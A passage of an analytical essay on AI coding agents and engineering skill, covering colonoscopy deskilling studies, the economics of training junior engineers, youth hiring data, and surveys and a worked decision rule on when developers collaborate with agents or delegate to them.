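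Vella and Blincoe cite one study, by Xu and colleagues, that measured activity directly. After GitHub Copilot arrived, core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code. This agrees with what engineers report about their work. But it is evidence about what engineers practice, and neither the study nor the three surveys tested whether experienced engineers have become worse at anything.

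### A measured decline in medicine

Doctors have, in effect, taken such a test while examining patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

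The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no record of how long each inspection took. Detection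 rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, perhaps partly because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible for the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends and seasonal variation among the possible explanations, and found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. In a letter to the journal, published under the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe only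 if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Polish study used a different measure, so the rows below show changes within each group, not which group did better.

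| | Before AI | AI period, AI on | AI period, AI off | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after it stopped using the AI than before it started, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors may still have lost some skill, because there were only six of them and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest loss.

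The studies don't contradict each other, because each measured something the other didn't. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may last only as long as people keep using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors had probably stopped searching as hard, rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. Or they may have missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure excludes. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed in Poland.

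The Polish result suggests that very experienced engineers may also perform worse within months, but the Norwegian result is a reason not to assume that the change is permanent. Neither result shows how large the effect would be for engineers, because their work is different. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a quick visual task, while a code reviewer can stop, reread the code and run an experiment.

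### Assembly language and plain language

Some engineers think the worry about losing skills is misplaced, because their profession has dropped skills before. Most programmers stopped learning assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, once compilers could write those instructions for them. An employee in Anthropic's study compared today's change to no longer having to build basic data structures by hand. Another said that people who talk about getting rusty assume coding will one day go back to how it was.

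Most programmers could safely stop reading a compiler's output because the language they write in has a defined meaning. If a program adds a refund to a running total, the language's definition determines what the result must be. If a compiler produces anything else, anyone can show that it is wrong by pointing to the definition. Thousands of people also use the same compiler every day, so they find most of its bugs, and each fix helps them all. Some bugs remain, and some languages leave certain cases undefined, so a few specialists still read the assembly.

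A request in plain language has no such definition. Suppose the engineer tells an agent to ignore duplicate refunds, and the agent treats two refunds of the same amount on the same order as duplicates. A customer returns a €30 lamp on Monday and an identical one on Tuesday, and never receives the second refund. The compiler translates the agent's code correctly, but the agent misinterpreted "duplicate". Other users of the same agent can't find the mistake for her, because it exists only in her shop's program. Somebody at the shop has to check the program and realise that a customer can return two identical lamps.

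This suggests that engineers can safely lose a skill if they can still tell without it when the AI has made a mistake. Remembering syntax is one such skill, since the compiler rejects a misplaced bracket. Drawing charts, which one Anthropic employee mentioned as a skill they had lost, is another, because a bad chart usually looks bad. Reasoning about simultaneous requests is not safe to lose for now, because faulty code can look fine and pass its tests, and only someone who understands the danger would think to send two requests at once.

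The list of skills that engineers can safely lose will probably grow. If AI reviewers come to catch simultaneous refunds more reliably than people do, engineers may be able to give up that kind of reasoning too. They would still have to decide what counts as a duplicate, but this takes more knowledge of the shop than of programming. Another of the employees pointed out that even the move to compilers left most engineers without a deep understanding of how programs use memory, and the profession accepted that loss because so few people needed the knowledge.

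### What a decisive study would measure

A convincing study would begin by testing experienced engineers before their way of working changed. Without AI, they would look for planted faults in unfamiliar code and diagnose a failing program. They would then review an agent's finished work with their usual tools. The faults would include wrong decisions as well as careless mistakes.

The researchers would then randomly assign the engineers to work mainly in co-developer mode, mainly in implementer mode, or with little AI, and repeat the tests with new material after six months and a year. They would need to record how people actually worked, since some engineers in the implementer group might still debug by hand to stay sharp. Everyone would then work without AI for a few weeks and retake the tests. Scores that recovered within days would point to a lapsed habit of attention, as the colonoscopy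 results suggest. If scores recovered slowly or not at all, the engineers would have lost the skill itself.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. Researchers would need roughly 385 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group finds 50% of the faults and another finds 60%. With 20 faults per person, that is about 20 engineers per group, or somewhat more in practice, because one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Recruiting them could be difficult. Many developers in METR's second productivity trial held back tasks rather than risk doing them without AI, so engineers might well refuse to spend a year in the group with little of it.

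The tests with and without AI could also produce different results. If engineers became worse at debugging alone but caught just as many faults with their usual tools, the lost skill would be like writing assembly language, which few engineers still need. If they also caught fewer faults in the agent's work, the paradox of supervision would be real, and companies using agents would have to budget for practice.

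## Who pays for training new engineers

An experienced engineer may be able to keep her skills with a few hours of practice a week. A new engineer needs years of practice and a lot of a senior colleague's time, and somebody has to pay for both. Until now, juniors have covered much of the cost by doing routine work.

### The apprenticeship bargain

A junior engineer at the online shop writes tests, repairs small faults and builds simple screens for the support team. The shop pays her less than this work is worth. In return, a senior engineer corrects her code, answers her questions and takes over when she gets stuck. After her training ends, the shop also gains for a while because her pay hasn't caught up with what she can do.

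Suppose training a new engineer costs the shop €40,000, mostly in senior engineers' time. While she learns, her work is worth €35,000 more than her wages, and afterwards the shop keeps another €10,000 of the gains from her training. The shop gets back €5,000 more than it spent, so it trains her.

Implementer mode removes much of the routine work. When the senior engineer gives a coding agent the refund specification, the agent writes the tests and the support screen within the hour. A junior could still do these jobs, but the shop can now get them done more cheaply. Suppose the value of her work falls from 35 to 15 as a result:

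| Thousands of euros (invented) | Before agents | Agents do the routine work |
|---|---|---|
| Junior's work during training, above her wages | 35 | 15 |
| Later gains that the shop keeps | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of training | 40 | 40 |
| Result for the shop | +5 | −15 |
| Result for the whole industry | +55 | +35 |

In the last row, the assumed value of a trained engineer to the industry is 60, which includes her higher pay and the 10 that goes to the shop. Training her would still be worthwhile overall, but the shop would lose money on it.

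A junior engineer has more to do in co-developer mode than in implementer mode, as long as she contributes some of the thinking. Srinivasa Desikan cites a junior engineer at a large San Francisco technology company who called himself "basically a proxy to Claude Code" because he passed his manager's instructions on to it. A manager could give Claude Code those instructions directly, so a junior in that position adds little in either mode.

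Meanwhile, trained engineers may become more valuable. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, it shuts out less expert workers and raises the value of the expertise that remains. The industry could therefore need trained engineers more while firms lose their reason to train them.

### Why no firm bears the full cost of a shortage

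Some of the 60 goes to the engineer as higher pay later in her career, so she has a reason to accept €15,000 less while she learns. That would be just enough for the shop to break even. But she has rent to pay, and borrowing is hard because a bank can't repossess her skills if she fails to repay the loan.

Another part goes to her future employers. *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent post by the economist Luis Garicano, explains Gary Becker's observation that firms are reluctant to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the person once the training is over. Firms get round this by having juniors bring in revenue as they learn. A law firm, for instance, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews, and so recover its costs before the lawyer leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses this way of paying for training.

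If the shop trains nobody, it avoids a loss of 15 now and can hope to hire reviewers whom other firms have trained. When most firms do the same, too few people will know how to spot a double refund. Firms will notice the shortage only years later, through higher salaries for good reviewers and more faults in released software. The shop will bear only a small part of that cost. Economists call the part that falls on others an externality.

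Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) discusses remedies such as firms requiring people to work for lower pay for a period after training, or governments offering grants or loans. In the example, a grant of 15 would secure a gain of 35 for the industry. A real scheme would cost more for each additional engineer, because firms would also claim the grant for juniors they would have trained anyway.

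### When a junior is still worth training

AI changes both what a beginner is worth and what a trained engineer can do. Garicano and Rayo (2025) model both effects in *Training in the Age of AI*. Their apprentice has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the firm teaches her gradually and profits from her work in the meantime. AI raises the level of skill she needs before she adds anything to what AI can do alone. It also raises what she can produce with AI once she is fully trained.

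The outcome depends on a ratio, which the first version of the paper defined as a trained person's output with AI divided by the output of AI alone. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse.

A simplified calculation shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the firm keeps everything the junior produces until her training ends, but she can leave at any time and earn a living with the skills she already has. If the firm teaches her too much too soon, she will leave. If both sides discount the future at 25% a year, the highest skill level the firm can give her without losing her grows at 25% a year, so longer training means starting her at a lower level. The firm's gain from *T* years of training is proportional to *T* × *e*^(−0.25*T*),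 which is greatest at four years. The junior then starts at 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the output she will finish with.

If an agent alone produces 30% of what a trained engineer produces with AI, a junior who starts at 37% is still useful and her training needn't change. If the agent reaches 50%, she has to start at 50% too. Going from 50% to 100% takes less than three years, so the firm has less to teach her and less time to profit from teaching it. If trained engineers produce enough with AI, that can make up for this, because each year of her work is then worth more.

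A revised version of *Training in the Age of AI* keeps the threshold but compares the trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Companies would find this comparison harder to estimate because they may employ nobody at exactly that level.

The model doesn't distinguish between co-developer and implementer mode, but the two would probably affect the floor and the ceiling differently. Implementer mode raises the floor directly, because the agent completes whole tasks alone. It can also raise the ceiling if a skilled engineer directs several agents well. Co-developer mode probably raises the floor less, because the work still needs a person throughout. A company that uses agents heavily might therefore still profit from training juniors, provided its trained engineers produce far more with agents than the agents produce alone.

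### Who learns from whom

A junior engineer's prospects also depend on who teaches her. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts need several novices for routine tasks. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's level of skill, so novices compete to work for the best experts. They can pay for this training by accepting lower wages, but wages can't fall below zero.

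When machines take over more routine tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire find work with less skilled experts, learn less, and later become weaker teachers. Output rises at first because machines do the routine tasks better, and because some experts who couldn't afford to hire novices now can. But skills grow more slowly in every later generation.

In Ide's numerical illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. If each period lasts ten years, as the discount rate in the illustration suggests, output changes as follows:

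| Years after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 10 | +41% |
| 20 | +19% |
| 30 | About equal |
| 40 | −16% |

Every novice has a job throughout, so counting junior jobs would not reveal the damage, which comes entirely from novices learning from weaker experts.

Ide's result depends on automation reducing the number of novices who work with the best experts, which may not happen. Suppose a senior engineer used to run one project with four juniors. If agents save her enough time to run three projects with two juniors each, six juniors learn from her instead of four. In the model, automating work that teaches nothing also does no harm, and new kinds of junior work speed up learning. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion, but acknowledges that the data don't track where displaced juniors end up.

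Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. The study drew on office closures at a large American company and the return-to-office rules that followed.

By this reasoning, implementer mode does harm if a senior engineer gives agents the work she used to share with juniors. Co-developer mode can do the same harm. If she discusses the refund design with an AI instead of a junior colleague, the junior never hears why card-first refunds were a bad idea. Either mode could support learning if the junior helped write the specification or joined the conversation with the AI. This is why Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that give access to good mentors, and warns against judging policy by the total number of entry-level jobs.

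### When people stop adding to shared knowledge

Engineers also learn from strangers, through documentation, forums and published code. According to *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how payment systems fail, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how this shop stores vouchers. Knowledge of the case is useless without the general knowledge. People produce both kinds when they try to solve their own problems, but they benefit personally only from what they learn about their own case. For example, an engineer who diagnoses a rare fault gains mainly by getting her system running again, and would gain little from publishing a clear explanation that helped many others.

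An AI that solves an engineer's particular problem saves her effort, so she also adds less to the general knowledge everyone shares. That knowledge goes out of date unless people keep renewing it. As it shrinks, effort becomes less rewarding, and people make even less. If the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, and the AI's advice on particular cases becomes useless too. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. As a sign of the mechanism in practice, they cite evidence that programmers post less on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow because they ask AI instead.

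In the model, general knowledge collapses completely only if effort is extremely sensitive to reward. For that to happen when knowledge is already scarce, a 1% fall in the reward for effort must reduce effort by more than about 4%. Otherwise, knowledge recovers. Many engineers also have reasons to learn that the model leaves out, such as curiosity or not wanting to be helpless during an outage.

The basic model also assumes that AI discovers no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, knowledge can still fall to a low level, but it doesn't disappear. The assumption may be less realistic for software than for most fields, since a coding agent can test an idea by running a program. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in a given period of the model is identical and generations don't overlap, so there are no older people to pass on what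 they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the main results about stability.

A summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy of temporarily banning agentic AI while people rebuild public knowledge, then permanently capping the AI's accuracy. Such a drastic policy would need much better evidence about how much people reduce their effort. Making human knowledge easier to share is a milder measure that also helps in the model.

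In implementer mode, the agent acts like the AI in this model because it fixes the fault in one particular system, and the engineer may learn nothing worth writing up. Co-developer mode helps only if she works something out herself. If she asks the AI for one fix after another, she is still getting ready-made answers to her own case, like the participants who learned least in the Trio experiment.

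### What the hiring data show

If training juniors is no longer profitable, we would expect firms to hire fewer of them but keep their experienced staff. American payroll records fit this pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at companies that use the payroll service ADP. The study divided occupations into five groups by how far language models could help with or take over their tasks.

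Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young people came from reduced hiring, since those in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave.

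Starting pay for young people had no obvious relationship with AI exposure. In the shop's calculation, a large enough pay cut would have kept training viable. The pay data are consistent with juniors being unable or unwilling to accept such a cut, but employers may just be slow to change pay, and the figures exclude bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9. This could mean that something other than AI affected graduate jobs, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was also much smaller in a national survey (2.2 points) than in the payroll data (13.2 points).

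Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, though adjusting for them barely changes the estimate from the payroll data. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. If juniors learn less when they are far from senior colleagues, remote work may damage the same bargain even without AI.

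Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France surveyed some 7,000 firms in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. This forecast covers staff in general, so it doesn't show whether firms are already hiring fewer juniors. The French Treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, sees an apparent slowdown in youth employment, but warns that companies sometimes blame AI for job cuts they make for other reasons.

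A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, which also occurred in jobs with little exposure to AI (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Earlier in the year, Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, couldn't tell whether recent trends came from AI or from other causes, such as the pandemic recovery and trade tensions with the United States. According to redim.ca's summary of their results, employment in coding-intensive professions grew overall, mainly among people aged 30 to 49, but stagnated among those under 30. Overall job growth therefore doesn't show that new programmers are finding work.

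None of these studies isolates the effect of how engineers use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest by using data on Claude conversations, which Anthropic classified as either automating a task or complementing the person doing it. Occupations with more automating use had weaker employment growth among people aged 22 to 25, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of automating use. The share of complementary use had no clear relationship with employment at that age.

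This resembles a comparison of implementer mode with co-developer mode, but each occupation gets only one set of scores, so a developer who designs features with an AI counts as having the same exposure as one who hands agents finished plans. Occupations with more automating use may also differ in other ways that affect hiring. Ide cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger that compares firms directly. It found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't adopt it, but it can't separate the two modes either. To do that, researchers would need to follow similar teams that used AI in different ways, and record how many juniors each team hired and who taught them.

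### Why the shortage may not come

AI could make the bargain work again by making training cheaper, since an AI tutor can answer many questions that used to interrupt a senior engineer. The shop in the example would break even again if this cut the cost of training from 40 to 25. Some trials suggest that AI needn't harm learning when the learner does most of the thinking. But an AI tutor can't explain the finance team's reasons if nobody recorded them. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also includes a warning that AI may take away the "productive struggle" through which early-career professionals develop judgment.

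Juniors might also become more valuable by taking on larger projects sooner. With an agent's help, a new engineer could build the whole refund feature in her first months instead of one support screen. If this raised the value of her work from 15 to 30, the shop would again break even. Kellogg Insight describes a hopeful future in which apprentices start with more skilled work and still have plenty to learn. But a senior engineer would have to check the larger project. If that raised the cost of training from 40 to 50, the junior's work would have to be worth 40 for the shop to break even, which is more than it was worth before agents arrived.

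Machines might take over checking before the shortage matters, and training reviewers would then waste their time and their employers' money. In the example, say a trained engineer is worth 60 if the industry still needs human reviewers and nothing if it doesn't. Training her is then worthwhile overall if the chance that it will need them is at least 42% (15 + 0.42 × 60 ≈ 40). Even with machine-checked proofs, somebody has to decide what to prove, but that may take fewer people, or people with different skills.

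If firms train too many reviewers, much of the loss falls on the juniors who spent years learning, whereas a shortage hurts the firms themselves because they can't fix it quickly. If a good reviewer takes seven years to train, a company that discovers in 2031 that it still needs more will have to wait until 2038 or outbid other companies for existing ones.

Firms may also cut training because they expect machines to take over. If the shop thinks there is an even chance that it won't need the junior once she is trained, it will value its later gains at 5 instead of 10. Its expected loss from training her then grows from 15 to 20, even if machines never learn to do her job.

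## Choosing and combining the two ways of working

Engineers decide task by task how much to work out with AI and how much to hand over to it. Each choice affects how good the result is, how well they understand it and how much practice they get.

### What agent users prefer

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) started their study, *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, with four experienced programmers who were early adopters of coding agents: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. In blog posts from 2025 and a recorded coding session, the four described leaving much of the coding to agents. They kept decisions about requirements and architecture, cut the work into pieces they could review, and held themselves responsible for whatever they released. Willison found code much easier to review when it started from his own detailed specification,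 because he only had to confirm that the agent had built what he asked for.

To find out whether other developers divide the work in the same way, Ververs and colleagues ran a survey in August and September 2026. They kept 242 responses, 171 of them from people who used coding agents at least monthly. The table shows how these 171 users would divide nine of the 19 tasks in the survey:

| Task | Mainly or only the human | About equal | Mainly or only the agent |
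|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing and criticising ideas for a plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
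| Implementing and checking with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Mechanical clean-up of existing code | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The first and fifth rows are in tension. Most users want a person to decide whether a change is ready, but over a third would leave most or all of the search for its faults to an agent. A person who approves code based on an agent's review is accountable for it but may know little about it. Users have also given agents some of the work of splitting tasks, which the four early adopters kept for themselves.

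Ververs and colleagues then described two styles of work, close to implementer mode and co-developer mode. They presented the first as leaving the developer free while the agent works, and the second as requiring continuous attention but giving the developer a good grasp of the result. Among agent users, 34% preferred to collaborate on a familiar change that was easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar or subtle task.

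In 154 written answers, some from non-users, people's reasons for collaborating or delegating mostly concern risk and understanding. People collaborate when they don't know the code, don't trust the agent with the task, want to understand the requirements and the code, or want to keep the work on course. They delegate when the request is clear and the result is easy to check, often so that they can do something else meanwhile. Only 14 answers included a purely personal preference, including one from a person who had coded for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line of code.

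The gap between 34% and 78% is large, but its cause is unclear. In the second scenario, mistakes would also be hard to see, and the developer would have to maintain the result. Any of these conditions alone might have changed people's answers. The descriptions of the two styles also told respondents what each was good for.

Ververs and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and 21 LinkedIn groups, so the sample doesn't represent any defined population. Of the respondents who named a country, 63% worked in Germany. Respondents in Germany and elsewhere divided the tasks similarly, which suggests that location may matter little, but the results could still be biased by who chose to answer a survey on coding agents. The answers are also only preferences, and nobody checked whether people who collaborated with AI on unfamiliar tasks produced better software.

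### What developers do when someone is watching

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers at work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years' professional experience.

The nine who used an agent within their own expertise reviewed every change it made. Three who worked outside theirs let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched its decisions and the running program closely, and two of them refused packages it tried to install. People therefore read less of the code when they knew less about the area, which is almost the reverse of what the preferences in the later survey would suggest. Perhaps reading unfamiliar code was too slow to seem worthwhile. With only three people, this is just a warning that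 staying involved with an agent doesn't always mean understanding its code.

The developers also combined planning with close control. Two built plans of 70 and 71 steps with an agent's help but never let it carry out more than six steps at once. Across all 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

In the survey, developers named tasks that they found suitable or unsuitable for agents:

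| Kind of task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Brainstorming | 11 | 5 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

Huang and colleagues recruited these respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so they probably liked agents more than most developers do, which makes their doubts about business logic stronger evidence. Agents have improved a great deal since the survey, so some of the third column may be out of date, especially the entry for old code. The doubts about business logic and vague requests will probably last longer, because a better model would still lack the facts it wasn't given.

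### A rule for choosing

The reasons people give for collaborating can be turned into a rule. Collaborate if:

extra attention < (error risk when delegating − error risk when collaborating) × cost of an error + later value of comprehension

Everything is in hours except the two risks, which are probabilities that a serious error survives review. Extra attention means the hours the engineer would spend collaborating, minus the hours she would otherwise spend writing the plan, reviewing the result and correcting it. The later value of comprehension is the time she will save on future changes and repairs because she knows the code. In these two invented cases, collaborating costs the same:

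| | Unfamiliar task | Familiar task |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attention | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Error risk when delegating | 30% | 5% |
| Error risk when collaborating | 15% | 3% |
| Cost of an error | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Later value of comprehension | 2 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Total benefit of collaborating | 3.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

For the unfamiliar task, the benefit is (0.30 − 0.15) × 10 + 2 = 3.5 hours, so she should collaborate. For the familiar one, it is (0.05 − 0.03) × 10 + 0.3 = 0.5 hours, so she should delegate.

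The choice is close in the unfamiliar case. More than half of the benefit comes from comprehension, so the engineer should delegate the code if she will never touch it again. If a better agent lowered the two risks to 20% and 10%, the benefit would fall to exactly three hours, and neither option would be better. As agents improve, the choice will therefore depend increasingly on the value of understanding the code.

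The conclusion is much more secure for the familiar case. Collaboration lowers the risk of an error by only two percentage points there, so it is worthwhile only if an error would do as much harm as losing 135 hours of work. A fault that refunds thousands of customers twice could easily do that much harm. But an hour of a colleague's time or a few more acceptance tests might reduce the risk just as much, so even then she should look for an option that takes less than three hours of her own time.

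Some of the three hours may not be extra. In *AI-led or Human-led Coding?*, Birnbaum argues that handing work to an agent only postpones the planning, since a careful developer still has to understand the problem and the consequences of the solution, and this may be harder once the code exists. Birnbaum works for thoughtbot, a consultancy that sells human-led development, and offers experience rather than measurements. Still, an engineer who intends to understand the code thoroughly in either mode should count only the difference in effort between the two. An engineer who would otherwise have skimmed the agent's code will spend more extra time collaborating, but will also gain more understanding.

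Delegating also saves her less usable time if she has to watch the agent or get back into other work. If that takes up half the hours saved, collaborating takes only an hour and a half more of her time than delegating. That wouldn't change either decision here, but it would change many closer ones.

The risk of error when delegating is the hardest number to estimate, particularly in code the engineer doesn't know. She may think a task is familiar because she hasn't yet noticed what is unusual about it. For example, "refund part of a payment" sounds like a small change to an existing feature. Before deciding, she can check quickly by spending twenty minutes asking questions about the existing code.

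The rule also leaves out skill formation. Suppose practice on the familiar task is worth four hours to an engineer over her career, but her employer gets only one of those hours before she leaves. Counting all four raises the benefit to 4.5, so she should collaborate. Her employer counts only one, which raises the benefit to 1.5, and would rather she delegated. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree about who pays for training, and a better estimate of the error risk won't settle that.

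### Exploring first, then delegating

So far the rule applies to the three hours as a whole, but the first hour of collaboration is probably worth more than the third. Suppose that in the unfamiliar case the first hour lowers the error risk from 30% to 20% and provides half of the comprehension. It returns 0.10 × 10 + 1 = 2 hours. The other two hours together return 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5 hours, which is less than the two hours they take. The engineer does best if she collaborates for an hour and then delegates. Her net gain is one hour, compared with half an hour if she collaborates throughout.

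Many developers already work this way. When respondents explained to Ververs and colleagues how they delegate, they most often described separate phases. They explore the problem with the agent, settle on a plan, let the agent carry it out, and review the result. One respondent first builds a minimal version that a human can easily understand, then hands over small tasks that can be checked systematically. Another follows a similar list of steps and then repeats them.

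On the first morning of work on partial refunds, the engineer might have the AI read the payment service and question her about anything the request leaves open. They build a prototype, which fails on the order paid partly by voucher. She takes the AI's questions about vouchers, rounding and exchange rates to the finance team. By the end of the day, she has settled eleven of the twelve decisions, leaving only disputes.

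She throws the prototype away and writes the specification, with the acceptance examples in her own words. She also tells the agent to stop and ask about any choice that affects how much money moves or who receives it. Then she divides the work into four parts: the table of refunds, the calculation, the connection to the bank, and the support team's screen.

The agent finishes the first two parts while she does other work. When it mixes up two columns in the table, she sends the code back with a one-line correction. She stays in implementer mode because the plan was right and the agent had only carried it out badly.

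During the third part, the agent stops. The bank sends a notice when a customer disputes a payment, and the existing service ignores these notices. The engineer could let the agent carry on by replying that the service should refuse refunds on disputed payments. Instead she asks what happens if the dispute comes after the refund, and works through an example with the AI. A customer pays €20 by card, gets a €10 refund, and then disputes the whole payment. The bank takes back €20, so the shop has paid out €30 on a €20 payment.

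Her plan wrongly assumed that the shop was finished with a refund once it had sent the money, so she goes back to exploring. She and a colleague from finance agree that the service should hold new refunds while a dispute is open and send the bank proof of any earlier refunds. She adds two acceptance examples and a field in the refund table, has the agent revise the first part, and reruns every test before the agent continues.

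A team needs to return to exploring only if the expected behaviour has to change. If every acceptance example is still correct, the agent can repair its code. If an example is wrong or missing, someone has to decide what the software should do, and another prompt to "fix the dispute problem" would leave that decision to the agent.

A colleague who took no part in the exploration also checks the code at the final review. The whole job takes about three days, though the agent's part takes only an hour. Most of the time goes into finding out what the shop wants.

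This routine is weakest at the handover. An engineer who is tired of discussing a problem can settle on a plan too soon, and once an agent has built something, she may be tempted to change the requirement to fit the code. Choosing the acceptance examples before the run makes that temptation easier to notice. The engineer in this example also gets little practice at coding or debugging, even if the project turns out well, so she needs another way to keep those skills.

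### Predicting before the AI answers

In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) recommends that new engineers form a hypothesis before prompting, ask "why" often, read the changes, predict what might fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand. This advice is based on experience, not a trial.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test of prediction. The researchers divided 82 programming students into eight groups. One group received the AI's code with an explanation. Another had to say what each step of the solution should do before the AI revealed the line of code for it. All the students then solved two similar problems without AI.

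Those who had to think ahead averaged 58%, compared with 32% for those who just received the code. The difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.058, against a threshold of 0.007 set to account for seven comparisons), and each group had only ten or eleven people. Thinking ahead also took about 50% longer. In a second study with 42 students, an improved version of the method helped people judge more accurately how well they could write similar code alone, without making the work feel more demanding.

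That second result matters for oversight because a reviewer who knows the limits of her own knowledge can ask for help. But the students had to predict the AI's solution, which confused some who had planned a different approach. An engineer who follows Osmani's advice describes her own solution before prompting, then compares it with the AI's. Writing two sentences beforehand takes about a minute. For the refund code, she might write "I expect a lock around the check and the write". If the agent's code has no lock, she has a specific question to ask.

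### Requiring explanations

Engineers can easily ask an AI to explain its code and then skim the answer. There is better evidence for having engineers explain the code themselves, which greatly improved learners' later repairs in the React experiment. Sankaranarayanan also found that, among people who used the AI's code freely, the six who succeeded had asked for explanations an average of 4.2 times per session, compared with 0.4 times for the 20 who failed. Because the six chose to ask, they may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

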